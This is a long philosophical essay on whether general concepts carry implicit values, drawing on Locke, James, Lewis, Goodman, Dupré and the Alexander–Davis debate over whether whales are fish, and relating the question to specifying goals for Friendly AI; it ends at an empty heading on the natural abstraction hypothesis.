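# Can an intelligent agent with limited knowledge use general concepts without implicit values?

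## What the question asks and why limited knowledge matters

A concept, such as "mushroom", "planet" or "theft", is a mental grouping that treats different things as alike for some purposes. A category is the set of things that a concept picks out. Every concept keeps some differences between things and ignores the rest. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what determines which differences an agent keeps, and in particular whether the agent's goals or values influence the choice even when the concept looks purely descriptive. The dispute matters for AI safety because anyone who wants to give a machine a goal has to state it using concepts, and a machine that learns for itself may not form the concepts its makers had in mind.

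### What a concept does

The psychologist Hampton (2024) explains in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* that a concept has two sides, the set of things it refers to and the properties that decide what belongs in the set. His example of a sharply defined concept comes from jury service in London. The judge told the jurors that before convicting someone of receiving stolen goods, they had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that it was already stolen at the time, and that the accused knew it was stolen. What the goods were or how much they cost made no difference to the verdict.

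Sorting things into kinds lets an agent infer properties it has not seen from properties it has. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* with the example of Socrates and the hemlock. Socrates' body does not exactly match the body of anyone hemlock has killed, but an observer who classes him as human by his general shape can still expect the poison to work on him. Sorting also helps an agent decide how to act. For example, a forager who has fallen ill from one mushroom can avoid the whole kind without testing each one.

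Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* gives a classic account of how people arrive at such groupings, in which making an idea more general always means leaving out detail. A child starts with ideas of particular people. To form the general idea of man, the child leaves out what is peculiar to Peter and James, Mary and Jane, and keeps what they have in common, adding nothing new. Leaving out the human shape as well, and keeping only a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion, gives the wider idea of an animal.

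### The argument from omniscience

An agent that knew every fact and could work out every consequence would not have to pay that cost. Given a mushroom, it could take the full description of the mushroom and of the person about to eat it, and compute what would happen. Deciding first whether the mushroom was "edible" would save it no work. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption. Suppose an agent knew only the complete probability distribution over things, meaning how likely every combination of properties is. It would already have everything that inference requires, he argues, so it would have no reason to draw boundaries. (It would also need the computing power to use what it knew, which is a large demand in its own right.)

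In *Critique of Judgment*, Kant drew a related contrast between human understanding and an "intuitive" understanding, which he thought people could at least conceive of. Human understanding works through general concepts, which leave open much about the particular things that fall under them. An intuitive understanding would not have to move from the universal to the particular. Kant used the contrast to explain why people cannot help seeing living things as designed, but it also implies that reliance on general concepts is a feature of one kind of mind rather than of thought in general.

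No actual agent has unlimited knowledge. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on how intelligence relates to goals, suggests that a better term for intelligence would be something like the ability to solve problems effectively given limited knowledge and resources. On that reading, an intelligent agent with limited knowledge is the normal case.

Limited knowledge matters even in toy problems. Yudkowsky borrows one from a machine-learning textbook, in which a program has to learn which days are good for tennis. Four features describe a day. The sky has three possible values, while air temperature, humidity and wind have two each, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day. A concept here is any rule that accepts some kinds of day and rejects the others, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible concepts. A learner that gives them all equal weight can never generalise. Even after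 it has seen 23 kinds of day, two rules fit the evidence equally well, one that accepts the last kind and one that rejects it.

Suppose instead that the programmer allows only rules that fix the value of some features and leave the others open. That leaves 109 concepts, and since each new example can eliminate about half of those remaining, a handful of examples may be enough. But the learner can no longer represent a rule such as "sunny or warm". With forty yes-or-no features, there are over a trillion possible things to classify, and without this restriction the number of possible concepts is two to the power of that number. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for a learner's prior leaning towards some rules over others that fit the data just as well. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is nearly all inductive bias, because evidence rules out so few concepts compared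 with the number the learner never considers.

An agent can be limited by its processing capacity as well as by a shortage of data. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) argues that abstractions, summaries that drop detail, arise because computing capacity is limited. The preprint *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) places limited and unlimited agents on a single scale. It models an agent as an information channel with a parameter, β, that is large when information is easy to process and small when it is hard. As β goes to infinity, the agent becomes the perfect maximiser of economics textbooks, which makes no compression errors, and as β goes to zero, it only follows its default habit. Every real agent, human or artificial, falls in between. Both works describe the unlimited agent as an idealisation, and in both the interesting behaviour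 comes from having to leave information out.

Locke would have accepted part of this. He thought people could not form and retain a distinct idea of every bird, beast and tree. But he added that a separate name for each thing would be of little use even if people could manage it. Knowledge grows by general views, he argued, and a name for a particular thing means nothing to a listener who has not met that thing. The first reason does not apply to an omniscient agent, which has nothing left to learn. The second applies if the agent takes instructions from people, because it would have to understand their groupings even if it never needed them for its own reasoning.

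The argument from omniscience shows only that a limited agent has to ignore some differences. It does not show that the agent's goals determine which ones, though the 2013 paper may suggest this when it says that an abstraction keeps only the information relevant "for a particular purpose". A general preference for simple rules might determine this instead, or the way properties cluster in the world. Neither is obviously a goal, and whether they count as values depends on what "value" means here.

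### Four senses of "implicit value"

People who ask whether concepts contain implicit values can have at least four different things in mind. It helps to have names for them.

*Standards* are the measures by which a learner counts one way of describing the world as better than another. The blogger srconstantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, names accuracy and simplicity as the usual ones. Machine-learning engineers often build both into a loss function, a formula that adds a penalty for wrong predictions to a penalty for complexity, and then pick the model with the lowest total. A forecaster applies a similar standard when she prefers a short rule that is right nine days in ten to a very long one that does slightly better. Such a standard could be called a value, but people with very different goals, such as a doctor and a poisoner, could share it.

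*Selection* concerns which features get attention. Locke noticed that most people speak of horses in general, while jockeys give individual horses proper names because they often need to mention one that is out of sight. The differences between horses are there for everyone, but jockeys have a reason to keep track of them.

*Boundary* concerns what a concept includes and what it leaves out. The Alignment Forum's entry *value laden* gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer without any important side effects. A cure that raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5% probably has no important side effect, but one that raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's emotional state probably does. Both are 5% changes in body chemistry, so the AI has to know something about what people care about to count only the second as important.

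In the *content* case, an evaluation is part of a concept's meaning. The same entry suggests that "poison" means something like a substance that has bad results for the human who takes it. People could agree on everything vodka does to the body and still disagree about whether it is a poison. The entry treats "important side effect" and "poison" as examples of one phenomenon, but values can influence a concept's boundary without being part of its content. Lawmakers set the age of legal adulthood partly based on what they want to protect, yet calling someone an adult is neither praise nor blame.

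Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the others. The jockeys' interests explain why they select individual horses to track, but have no bearing on where one horse stops and the next begins. The concept of hydrogen meets any chemist's standards of accuracy and simplicity, but the word "hydrogen" doesn't express approval of hydrogen. The argument that all concepts are value-laden because every learner prefers accurate models is therefore mistaken, since "value" means different things in the premise and the conclusion.

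Two of the senses also make the original question too easy, so the real disagreement is about selection and boundary. If standards count as values, every learner needs values, because a learner without any standard has no reason to prefer one of the sixteen million tennis concepts to another. If only content counts, many concepts, such as hydrogen, are free of values.

### Goals, ontologies and Friendly AI

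So far the question has been whether concepts depend on goals. Goals also depend on concepts, which made the question pressing for people thinking about advanced AI.

A goal here means a state of the world that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gives the standard example of a thermostat, which turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers the house towards 73. He points out that an astronomical number of different physical states fit the description "the house has a temperature of 73". Even this simple goal groups together states that differ in almost every detail.

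A utility function extends the idea of a single target to a full ranking by giving each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. What counts as an outcome depends on the agent's ontology, the full set of concepts it uses to describe the world (srconstantin, 2015). Two people can disagree about how much X matters only if both have a concept of X. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) applies the point to an imaginary machine whose utility function is the number of paperclips in the world. The machine's model of the world has to contain paperclips, and according to the essay we understand very little about what it would take for a model to identify them.

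"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed so that its goals are and remain beneficial to people. He explained the idea at length in *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published in June 2001. The term refers to outward behaviour, meaning actions that benefit people and do not harm them, whatever kind of mind produces them. It applies to any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far beyond human ability.

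Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to tell such a system what to do in every situation. He thought that managing without such instructions was nearly part of the definition of intelligence. His design is for a mind that abstracts its concepts from experience and keeps forming new ones. In one example, a system starts out 98% confident that fulfilling a user's request leads to Friendly results. Its programmers then tell it that some of the results were unfriendly. Eventually the system forms a new generalisation that covers the failures but not the successes, and uses it to decide which requests to be wary of.

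That flexibility is useful, but it means that the designers do not fix the concepts the system uses to understand its goals. Yudkowsky discussed one consequence in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Suppose programmers train an AI by labelling pictures of smiles as positive and pictures of frowns and cats as negative. Nothing in a picture marks it as a positive example, and an enormous number of concepts fit all the labels so far. The AI's inductive bias determines which concept it learns, and this may not be the one the programmers meant.

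A concept can also fail after working well for years. In an interview for AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts underlying a goal break down. His example is the ether, the medium that physicists once believed carried light and then dropped from their theories. A goal about the ether would then have referred to nothing. Whether "person" or "harm" could break down in the same way in a machine's picture of the world depends on where concepts come from, and there are three main views on this.

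The first is that there is a fact about how good a concept is, but only relative to something an agent wants to do, as srconstantin puts it. The second is that things in the world cluster, and any capable learner does best to draw simple boundaries around the clusters, whatever its goals. The third is that most concepts can be learned from the facts alone, but some, such as "important side effect", cannot be learned reliably without knowing what people care about, and a Friendly AI would need these.

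## The view that goals decide which categories are useful

The first of these views is much older than AI. William James stated it boldly in 1890 in *The Principles of Psychology*, where he argued that a property becomes a thing's essence only when somebody wants something. By essence he meant the property that makes a thing the kind of thing it is.

### James on what makes a property essential

James used the example of the sheet of paper he was writing on. It was a surface for ink, a combustible, a thin thing, an American thing, and a thing one furlong east of a certain stone in his neighbour's field. While he was writing, he had to think of it as a surface for ink, but if he had wanted to light a fire and had nothing else to burn, he would have had to think of it as fuel. Neither description is truer than the other. He concluded that the essence of a thing is the property that is "so important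 for my interests" that he can neglect the others.

People can be classified in as many ways as paper can. An army supply officer needs to know how many pounds of food a man eats in a day, and a general needs to know how many miles the man can march. A chair-maker cares about the man's shape, and a theatre manager cares about what he will pay for an evening's show. Each picks out one property of the man, draws the right practical conclusion from it and ignores the rest.

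In a footnote, James rejected the objection that some descriptions go deeper than others, as when water seems to be H2O in a way that it isn't a drink. He wrote that water is H2O, a solvent for sugar and a drink "with equal reality", and that chemists put the formula first because it is the handiest description for making deductions and writing short definitions. This reply is less decisive than he made it sound, because people with very different goals, such as a brewer, a farmer and a poisoner, all need to work out what water will do, and a description that is good for deduction is useful to all of them.

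James also supposed that a God could see every part of the universe at once, without emphasising any of it. People can't, partly because they can do only one thing at a time. "My thinking is first and last and always for the sake of my doing," he wrote. On this account, people must select because they are limited in what they can do as well as in what they know.

James's account of reasoning explains how interests determine which features of a thing we pick out. Suppose a shopper wants to know whether a piece of cloth will fade. She can't tell from the cloth as a whole, which James calls S, so she looks for some feature of it, M, that is connected to fading, P. If she notices that the colour contains an unstable dye, she can infer that the cloth will fade, even if she has never seen that cloth before. The conclusion she is after guides her search. If she had wanted to know whether the cloth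 would keep her warm, the dye would have been irrelevant, and she should have thought of the cloth as, say, a thick weave.

However, her interest in fading doesn't make the dye unstable. James recognized this, and imagined a world in which all properties were independent of each other, so no one could infer one from another. Reasoning would be impossible there, whatever people wanted. In the actual world, some properties reliably occur together, so a reasoner who picks one out can infer others.

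James therefore shows that interests influence which features get attention. He gives less support to the idea that they influence where a category's boundaries lie. Once the shopper has decided to sort cloth by whether it contains the dye, the facts about the cloth determine which pieces belong in the category.

James thought even selection depended only partly on interests. He considered practical and aesthetic interests the strongest influence on what a creature notices. A dog picks out smells and a horse picks out sounds, and a country boy learns to tell the blackberry from other shrubs because he can eat the fruit. But when one thing reminds a person of several others that resemble it, the feature they share can also stand out by itself. James ranked this process second in importance, and thought that in gifted minds it happens without any deliberate search.

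### Concepts as tools for getting reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties, makes James's idea more precise. It distinguishes a state's reward, which the agent receives immediately, from its value. The value is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, usually with later rewards counting for less. If state A brings no reward but leads straight to state B, which brings a reward of 5, then A has a value of about 5.

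Now suppose that an animal can find food in one place, and that there are four other places from which a single move takes it there. The four may look nothing alike. One might be a gap in a hedge and another the bank of a stream. But they are alike in the respect that matters to a hungry animal, so it does well to form one concept that covers all four. It also does well to separate two clearings that look identical if a predator lives in one of them. (A program that learned to play Atari games from their scores arranged some of its game screens in a similar way.)

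Reward here influences where the boundaries between categories fall, as well as which categories the animal selects. If the animal stops needing food and starts needing shelter, the four places may no longer have anything useful in common, and the best grouping changes even though the places are the same. In evolutionary terms, this makes concepts tools for applying what an animal has learned in one situation to another. They helped animals get food and avoid danger in unfamiliar situations, and animals that did so left more offspring.

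Land ownership is a human example. Before there were aircraft, it made little practical difference whether owning a field included owning the air far above it. Once people could fly, they had to decide, and they let aircraft pass over at a sufficient height without the owner's permission. The reasons were probably practical. A high-flying plane does the owner no harm, and flying would be close to impossible if a pilot needed permission from everyone below. Before radar, a ban would also have been very hard to enforce. People extended the concept of ownership to best serve what they already valued, rather than discovering what it had meant all along. A landowner who cared most about controlling everything above his soil would have extended it differently.

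This is a good example of values fixing a boundary. But people created the institution of ownership for their own purposes, so we would expect those purposes to influence it. Similar examples are harder to find for a concept such as hydrogen.

Reward also can't explain every concept that people form. Brains appear to do a lot of unsupervised learning, finding patterns without being given correct answers or rewards. As children mature, they come to understand that the volume of a glass is different from its height, and this is probably not because they were rewarded for making the distinction. Nerve cells that are active together tend to strengthen their connections, which may produce many groupings that serve none of the person's goals.

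A defender of the theory can reply that curiosity is rewarding too, so a child who enjoys finding a pattern is still learning for reward. This is partly true, since people are curious about different subjects and their curiosity affects which concepts they acquire. But if finding any pattern counts as a reward, the theory shows only that learners have standards, and agents with opposite goals can share those standards.

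### A loop between goals and concepts

srconstantin holds that there is a fact about how good a concept is, but only relative to a goal, so concepts are not just a matter of taste. Philosophers invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Nobody would want to use it, and srconstantin agrees that "green" is a better concept, because of what people want to do with colour words. Ordinary colour words vary too. The Japanese word *ao* covers both blue and green, and English speakers in the seventeenth century counted lavender as blue. Having many colour words may be worthwhile in a world full of bright synthetic dyes, while people who lived before such dyes managed with fewer.

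The same point applies to image recognition. A program needs a measure of similarity to group similar pictures, and researchers have proposed many. No one can say which is best in general. Once researchers agree on a task, such as labelling a shared set of pictures correctly, they can test which measure does best. The result is objective, although the choice of task wasn't. This again concerns selection, because the task determines which similarities count.

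The difficulty is that goals are themselves stated in concepts. In srconstantin's model, an agent has a network of concepts and attaches a value to each. A situation activates some concepts more than others. Standing a few yards from a lion, for example, activates "tan", "lion" and "danger". If the activations are f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and the values are v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, then the agent's overall judgement of the situation is the weighted sum

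f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

When an agent adds a concept to the network, it adds a term to this sum and so changes what it can care about. For example, someone who has never heard of other planets can't want to explore them. The agent needs goals to judge whether a new concept is worth having, but adopting the concept may change those goals.

srconstantin's solution is for the agent to judge every change by its present concepts and values. It predicts how it would act if it had the new concept, predicts what would happen as a result, and asks how much it likes that outcome now. Suppose someone offers you a pill that would turn you into a sociopath. After taking it you might be glad to be free of your concern for other people. You refuse it anyway, because the person making the decision doesn't want to become like that.

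The loop also has a starting point. Pain and pleasure are evaluations that an agent experiences directly, without needing to build a concept first, and babies may be born with a few simple perceptual concepts. Each new set of concepts can then grow out of the previous one. This makes the loop less vicious, but two problems remain. Agents that start in different places may end up with different concepts, even if each agent's concepts pass all its own tests. An agent may also reject a concept that would have helped it, because it has to predict the benefits using an understanding of the world that lacks that concept. For example, someone who has no idea of infection will struggle to see how the word "sterile" would be useful.

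### Can a category boundary be false?

In the view described so far, facts about the world determine whether a concept serves a given goal. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a stronger version in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), arguing that a boundary can be unhelpful but never false.

Alexander imagines a time traveller who tries to convince King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon uses the Hebrew word *dag* for a finned creature that swims in the sea and *behemah* for a creature with legs that walks on land. The visitor explains that whales have tiny hairs and are genetically closer to cows than to herring. Solomon doesn't dispute this, but he wants to know which ministry should manage whale oil production, and the Ministry of Dag is on the coast and has ships. Even after ten years of lessons in evolution, he could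 reasonably say that biologists should invent a new word for branches of the family tree.

Alexander compares drawing a category to drawing a national border. A United Nations committee dividing land between two states could draw a very stupid border, for instance by giving one state's largest city to the other. The border would achieve none of the committee's aims, but it would not be a factual error. Similarly, the only thing wrong with a category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be that it is useless for any purpose Alexander can think of. Statements about particular properties can be false, such as the claim that whales are as closely related to herring as herring are to salmon.

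Alexander thinks that people have to choose how to classify borderline cases. Typical planets are large and round, have cleared their orbits, and move in the same plane as the others. Because these features usually occur together, one word can summarise them all. Pluto has some of them and lacks others, so astronomers met and chose a rule. Alexander applies the same reasoning to gender. He argues that chromosomes and self-identification are alternative tiebreakers, that neither is the true one, and that the distress of transgender people is a good reason to prefer self-identification.

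This is the most direct claim about boundaries that any of these writers makes. The best-known reply is *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* by Zack Davis, who writes on the forum LessWrong. Davis recalls working out in 2019 the specific senses in which dolphins do and do not cluster with fish. He also criticises both sides of the earlier argument, calling Yudkowsky's original dismissal of the idea that dolphins are fish "sloppy and flawed" and complaining that Yudkowsky later reversed his position completely.

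Davis accepts that ancient sailors had a legitimate reason to group dolphins with fish. Someone told that a dolphin is one of the swimming, finned animals can predict its streamlined shape, but would be wrong to predict that it lays eggs, as about 97% of known fish species do. Dolphins resemble fish in shape and habitat, and cows in how they breathe and reproduce. A person's values may determine which of these traits they compare, but the result of the comparison depends on the animals.

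Suppose someone has to guess a whole number from 1 to 8, with each equally likely, and her penalty is the square of her error. Her best guess is 4.5, and her average penalty is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even lowers the average penalty only to 5, while learning whether it is in the range 1 to 4 or 5 to 8 lowers it to 1.25. Both hints rule out half of the possibilities, so by the usual measure they contain the same amount of information, but the second is much better because she wants her guess to be close. If she instead wanted to know whether that number of people could be divided into pairs, the first hint would answer her question and the second wouldn't help. Her goal determines which errors matter, but once that is settled, she doesn't get to choose which category is better.

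Davis distinguishes changing a word from changing a concept to answer whether she could choose the category she liked and keep making good predictions. Imagine two equally common kinds of object. Three measurements of the first kind are typically 1, 2 and 3, and those of the second are 2, 4 and 6. Someone widens the name of the first kind to cover both, but promises that when he sees an object whose first measurement is 2, he will still predict 4 and 6 for the others. If he were relying on the wider category, he would predict its averages, 3 and 4.5. To get 4 and 6, he must still be using the old distinction, even though he now calls both kinds by the same name.

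Solomon can call whales *dag* without making mistakes because he has other ways to keep track of the fact that they give birth to live young. His example shows that people may choose their words, but not that they could rearrange the concepts they use to predict things without losing anything.

Changing words can also have drawbacks. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one-third have high pay and a grand title. Job-seekers can then tell from a job's title whether its pay is high or low, which is 0.918 bits of information. If employers start giving grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs because staff like them, a title carries only about 0.25 bits of information about pay. The new titles may please the people who hold them, but job-seekers have lost most of a useful signal. Davis thinks this is the usual result of moving a category's boundary because of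 how the label makes people feel, and he compares it to lying some of the time.

The comparison with lying seems too strong when everybody knows about the change. A speaker who openly explains a new boundary isn't deceiving anyone, even if listeners would have found the old one more informative. Words also have uses other than prediction. If a device could make everyone in a room hallucinate a log fire, and most homeowners liked it as much as the real thing, they might well tell an architect to "include a fireplace" and mean that either kind will do. The word would then be an efficient way to give an instruction, even though it would be a poor guide to whether the room will be warm. Davis responds to cases like this by saying that the homeowners care about the experience of a fire and not its heat, so the device and a real fireplace really are alike in the respect that matters to them.

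If so, the disagreement with Alexander is narrower than it first looks. Both accept that there can be several good ways to group the same animals and that purposes help to decide between them. They disagree about whether the effects of using a label, such as relieving someone's distress, are the same kind of reason for choosing it as the features it helps people predict. Davis has shown that ignoring prediction has drawbacks, but statistics can't determine whether other benefits ever outweigh them.

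### Whether perception itself follows payoff

The argument with Davis depended on the assumption that people can at least see the animals as they are. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman doubts even this. In his interface theory, perceptions are like icons on a computer screen. An icon helps the user manage a file without resembling anything inside the machine, and evolution may have given animals perceptions that guide behaviour without resembling the world.

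Hoffman's "fitness beats truth" theorem supports this view by comparing two strategies. Suppose an animal gets an ambiguous signal from each of two places. Using the "truth" strategy, it works out the most likely state of each place and chooses the place whose most likely state is better. Using the "fitness" strategy, it averages the payoff over all the states each place could be in and chooses the place with the higher average. Say the first place has a 40% chance of being in a state worth 10 and a 30% chance of being in each of two worthless states, while the second is worth 6 in every state. An animal using the truth strategy chooses the first place, because its most likely state is worth 10, but one using the fitness strategy chooses the second, because the first is worth only 4 on average.

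According to the theorem, if payoffs are assigned to states at random, the fitness strategy will usually win, and it becomes almost certain to win as the number of distinct perceptions grows. This result depends on three assumptions. The "truth" strategy discards all information about the less likely states, but an animal that kept accurate probabilities for every state could calculate the same averages as the fitness strategy and do just as well. Random payoffs rule out the tendency, common in nature, for similar states to have similar consequences. The payoffs also stay fixed, although an animal whose needs change would have more use for accurate perception. The theorem supports a claim about selection, that an animal with one fixed set of needs can often do without information that makes no difference to those needs.

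### Many real groupings, chosen by interest

The moderate version of the view holds that groupings exist whether or not anyone uses them, and that goals decide which ones are useful. The philosopher John Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that everyday ways of classifying organisms "may be just as objectively real" as those of biologists, but have different motives behind them. Philosophers call this kind of position promiscuous realism because it treats the groupings as real and accepts a great many of them.

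His simplest example is the onion. Biologists have found no reason to put all the plants that people call onions into a group of their own. Cooks do have a reason, since there are presumably objective facts about certain plants that make them good for flavouring stews. Cooks sort plants this way because of their interests, but the plants' properties determine which ones belong in the category. A cook can therefore be mistaken about a particular plant, which would not be possible if the category were just a decision.

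Dupré is sceptical of the claim that scientists discovered that whales are not fish, because he doubts that "fish" is a scientific category. It covers lampreys, sharks and salmon, and a shark is barely more closely related to a salmon than either is to a lamprey. The usual definitions also have exceptions. Some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, and one lungfish gets only about 10% of its oxygen through its gills. Leaving dolphins out of the category "whale" makes no biological sense either, because they are more closely related to the toothed whales than the toothed whales are to the baleen whales. Dupré thinks people leave them out because they aren't big enough.

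He once argued that whales are fish. He later withdrew this because nearly all educated people now refuse to call a whale a fish, and he thinks their usage decides what an ordinary word means. But he still thinks people made the change for a bad reason. Children could have learned that whales are mammalian fish. They would then have known that whales are warm-blooded and suckle their young, and that "fish" is a loose everyday word for animals of a certain kind that live in water.

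Dupré also mentions a case that resembles one of Solomon's, a notorious nineteenth-century lawsuit in New York about whether whale oil was subject to a tax on fish oil. A court in that position has to decide whether the tax is owed, even though whales are like fish in some ways and unlike them in others. The purpose of the tax therefore seems at least as relevant as the whale's anatomy.

Dupré's argument, like James's, mostly supports selection. But size raises a question about boundaries that the onion example doesn't. If being a whale depends partly on being very large, someone has to decide how large, and nothing about the animals will settle it unless there happens to be a gap in size between the biggest dolphins and the smallest whales. Promiscuous realism works best where such gaps exist and people only have to choose which ones to use.

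All of these examples concern concepts that look descriptive, but many of the concepts people argue about most also guide action. Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, focuses mainly on this second group. Whether the concepts he discusses apply depends on how the world is, applying them usually gives people a reason to act, and some cultures have them while others don't. "Blasphemy" and "chivalry" are older examples, and "genocide" and "gaslighting" are more recent ones. Philosophers call such concepts thick because they contain a good deal of description as well as an evaluation. For example, we learn much more about what happened from hearing that someone was cowardly than from hearing that he did wrong.

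Queloz asks what reason anyone has to think in such terms. Checking whether a judgement is correct won't answer this. A seventeenth-century judge could have been right that a pamphlet was blasphemous by the standards that everyone around him accepted, and a critic could still object to his thinking in terms of blasphemy. Queloz compares criticising a judgement to finding an error in how a computer follows its rules, and criticising a concept to asking whether the computer should have different rules. Since a concept determines what its users treat as a reason, he calls the reasons for using it "reasons for reasons". He looks for them in people's needs, as the book's subtitle, *Tailoring Thought and Language to Need*, indicates.

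One rival approach judges concepts by how well they match the structure of the world. Queloz discusses the philosopher Theodore Sider, who thinks a community could have only true and well-supported beliefs and still have the wrong concepts, because its concepts don't match that structure. Sider's main examples come from fundamental physics. Queloz objects that concepts do more than represent things, because applying them also has many consequences. Calling an act a betrayal justifies anger and perhaps ending a friendship, and someone deciding whether to keep the concept has to consider whether those consequences are worth having.

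Queloz's thick concepts are examples of implicit value in the content sense. His argument doesn't depend on every concept being thick, so someone could agree with him about blasphemy and with Sider about electrons.

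## The view that the world decides, whatever the goals

Supporters of the second view think the world makes some groupings better than others, and that any agent trying to predict events has reason to use the better ones, whatever it wants. Philosophers have usually described these groupings as natural kinds, groups whose members belong together whether or not anyone has noticed. Gold, water and tigers are standard examples. The usual metaphor, which goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, is that good concepts carve nature at its joints.

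"Natural" here means "not arbitrary", so something man-made can still be a natural kind. Valero Alzaga (2022), in *Naturalness, Amelioration, and Sex*, points out that chemists have to make some elements in the laboratory, and that these are just as good candidates for natural kinds as their neighbours in the periodic table. By contrast, a grouping such as "things discovered on a Tuesday" is arbitrary.

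### Natural properties

In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis extended the idea from kinds to properties. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example that, for Lewis, negative charge is far more natural than the property of either having negative charge or belonging to a spoon. An electron and a spoon handle share the second property, but that doesn't make them alike. Naturalness comes in degrees, and a few properties, perhaps including negative charge, are perfectly natural.

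One argument for the distinction is that if all properties counted equally, no two things would resemble each other more than any other two. This is because the things in any collection share a property that nothing else has, if only membership of that collection. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, concluded that without objective facts about how things compare, the only real structure in the universe would be the number of things in it.

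Lewis also needed natural properties for his account of scientific laws. He thought that the laws are the axioms of the system that best describes everything that happens, where a good system is both simple and informative. But if "F" meant "exists in a world exactly like ours in every detail", then "Everything is F" would be a very short law that implied every fact. Lewis ruled this out by requiring the laws to use words for natural properties.

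Lewis firmly rejected the idea that some properties are more natural because people happen to think in terms of them, as quoted by Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) in *Conceptual spaces*. Sider's view that a community can have only true beliefs and still have the wrong concepts depends on a position similar to Lewis's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, critics reply that Lewis and his followers mistake human concerns and purposes for a feature of the world.

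Even if Lewis was right, an agent would still have to choose which natural kinds to use. The same animal is an echidna, a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Scholz and Vosgerau note that most realists today accept several ways of organising the natural world, so someone who wants to know what the animal eats can use a different natural kind from someone who wants to know whether it has a spine.

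### The puzzle of grue

A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why prediction needs some distinction of this kind. He used the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2050, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that emeralds first examined in 2050 or later will be blue.

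We can make endlessly many other rules that fit the same evidence by changing the date or replacing blue with red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman concluded that learning from experience requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we can extend from observed cases to new ones, from those we can't extend.

Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise, would have to mention a date to define "green". This is a problem for the suggestion that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a date. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks 2006) considers this suggestion and others, including the view favoured by Lewis's followers that grue is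 an unnatural property.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors based a different answer on how people perceive similarity. He arranged colours in a space with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness, so that similar colours are close together. He proposed that a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green is convex, but grue is not if time is added as another dimension, because it switches from the green region to the blue one in 2050.

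Scholz and Vosgerau object that this only shows that green is economical for creatures like us. Researchers build the space from people's judgements of similarity, so different judgements would produce a different space. Someone could even choose a space in which his favourite properties are convex. Scholz and Vosgerau also argue that the theory does not distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones, and that which concepts are natural must depend more on the world.

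Grue is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that only goals make concepts good or bad, because it is a bad concept for almost any purpose. srconstantin says that "green" is better because of what people want to do with colour words. But a jeweller, a thief and a painter want to do different things with emeralds, and all three would be worse off if they expected new ones to be blue. Valero Alzaga quotes the philosopher Richard Boyd, who wrote that "gruified gardening would be as unsuccessful as gruified mineralogy".

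A learner can't tell from this view which concepts are natural. Someone who expects emeralds to be blue in 2050 has the same evidence as everyone else. If green is more natural than grue, that explains why a learner biased towards green will succeed, but the learner needs that bias before seeing the evidence that would justify it.

### Naturalness as support for prediction

Valero Alzaga's account of naturalness avoids some of the mystery in Lewis's. He identifies a kind's naturalness with its projectibility, meaning how well it supports predictions and generalisations. Someone who learns that an animal is a tiger can predict that it hunts, eats meat and can run at 65 km/h. Zoologists who see an unfamiliar behaviour in one member of a species can also assume that it occurs in the others. By contrast, learning that something was discovered on a Tuesday lets us predict almost nothing else about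 it.

Earlier philosophers usually required more than this. Some thought that each natural kind has an essence, a property that all its members share and that makes them what they are. Biological species don't fit this account, because a mutation can remove almost any trait from a member of the next generation. Boyd required only a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, such as interbreeding or shared descent, but critics doubted that chemical elements have such a mechanism. For Valero Alzaga, it doesn't matter what holds a kind together as long as the predictions succeed.

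On his account, kinds can be more or less arbitrary. "Pet" seems more arbitrary than "tiger" but less arbitrary than "animal belonging to the emperor", and "tiger" may be more arbitrary than "gold". A kind is more projectible if it supports more generalisations or if those generalisations have fewer exceptions. Electrons may support only a few generalisations, but these hold everywhere.

Goals can re-enter when someone has to compare kinds, for example to decide whether a kind that supports a hundred rough generalisations is more natural than one that supports three exact ones. Even "heavier than my head" supports a few predictions. Valero Alzaga dismisses them as uninteresting, but they might interest someone choosing a stone to hold a door open. "Tiger" is clearly more natural than "discovered on a Tuesday" by any reasonable measure, but when two kinds each support predictions that the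 other doesn't, the facts about projectibility may not produce a single ranking.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

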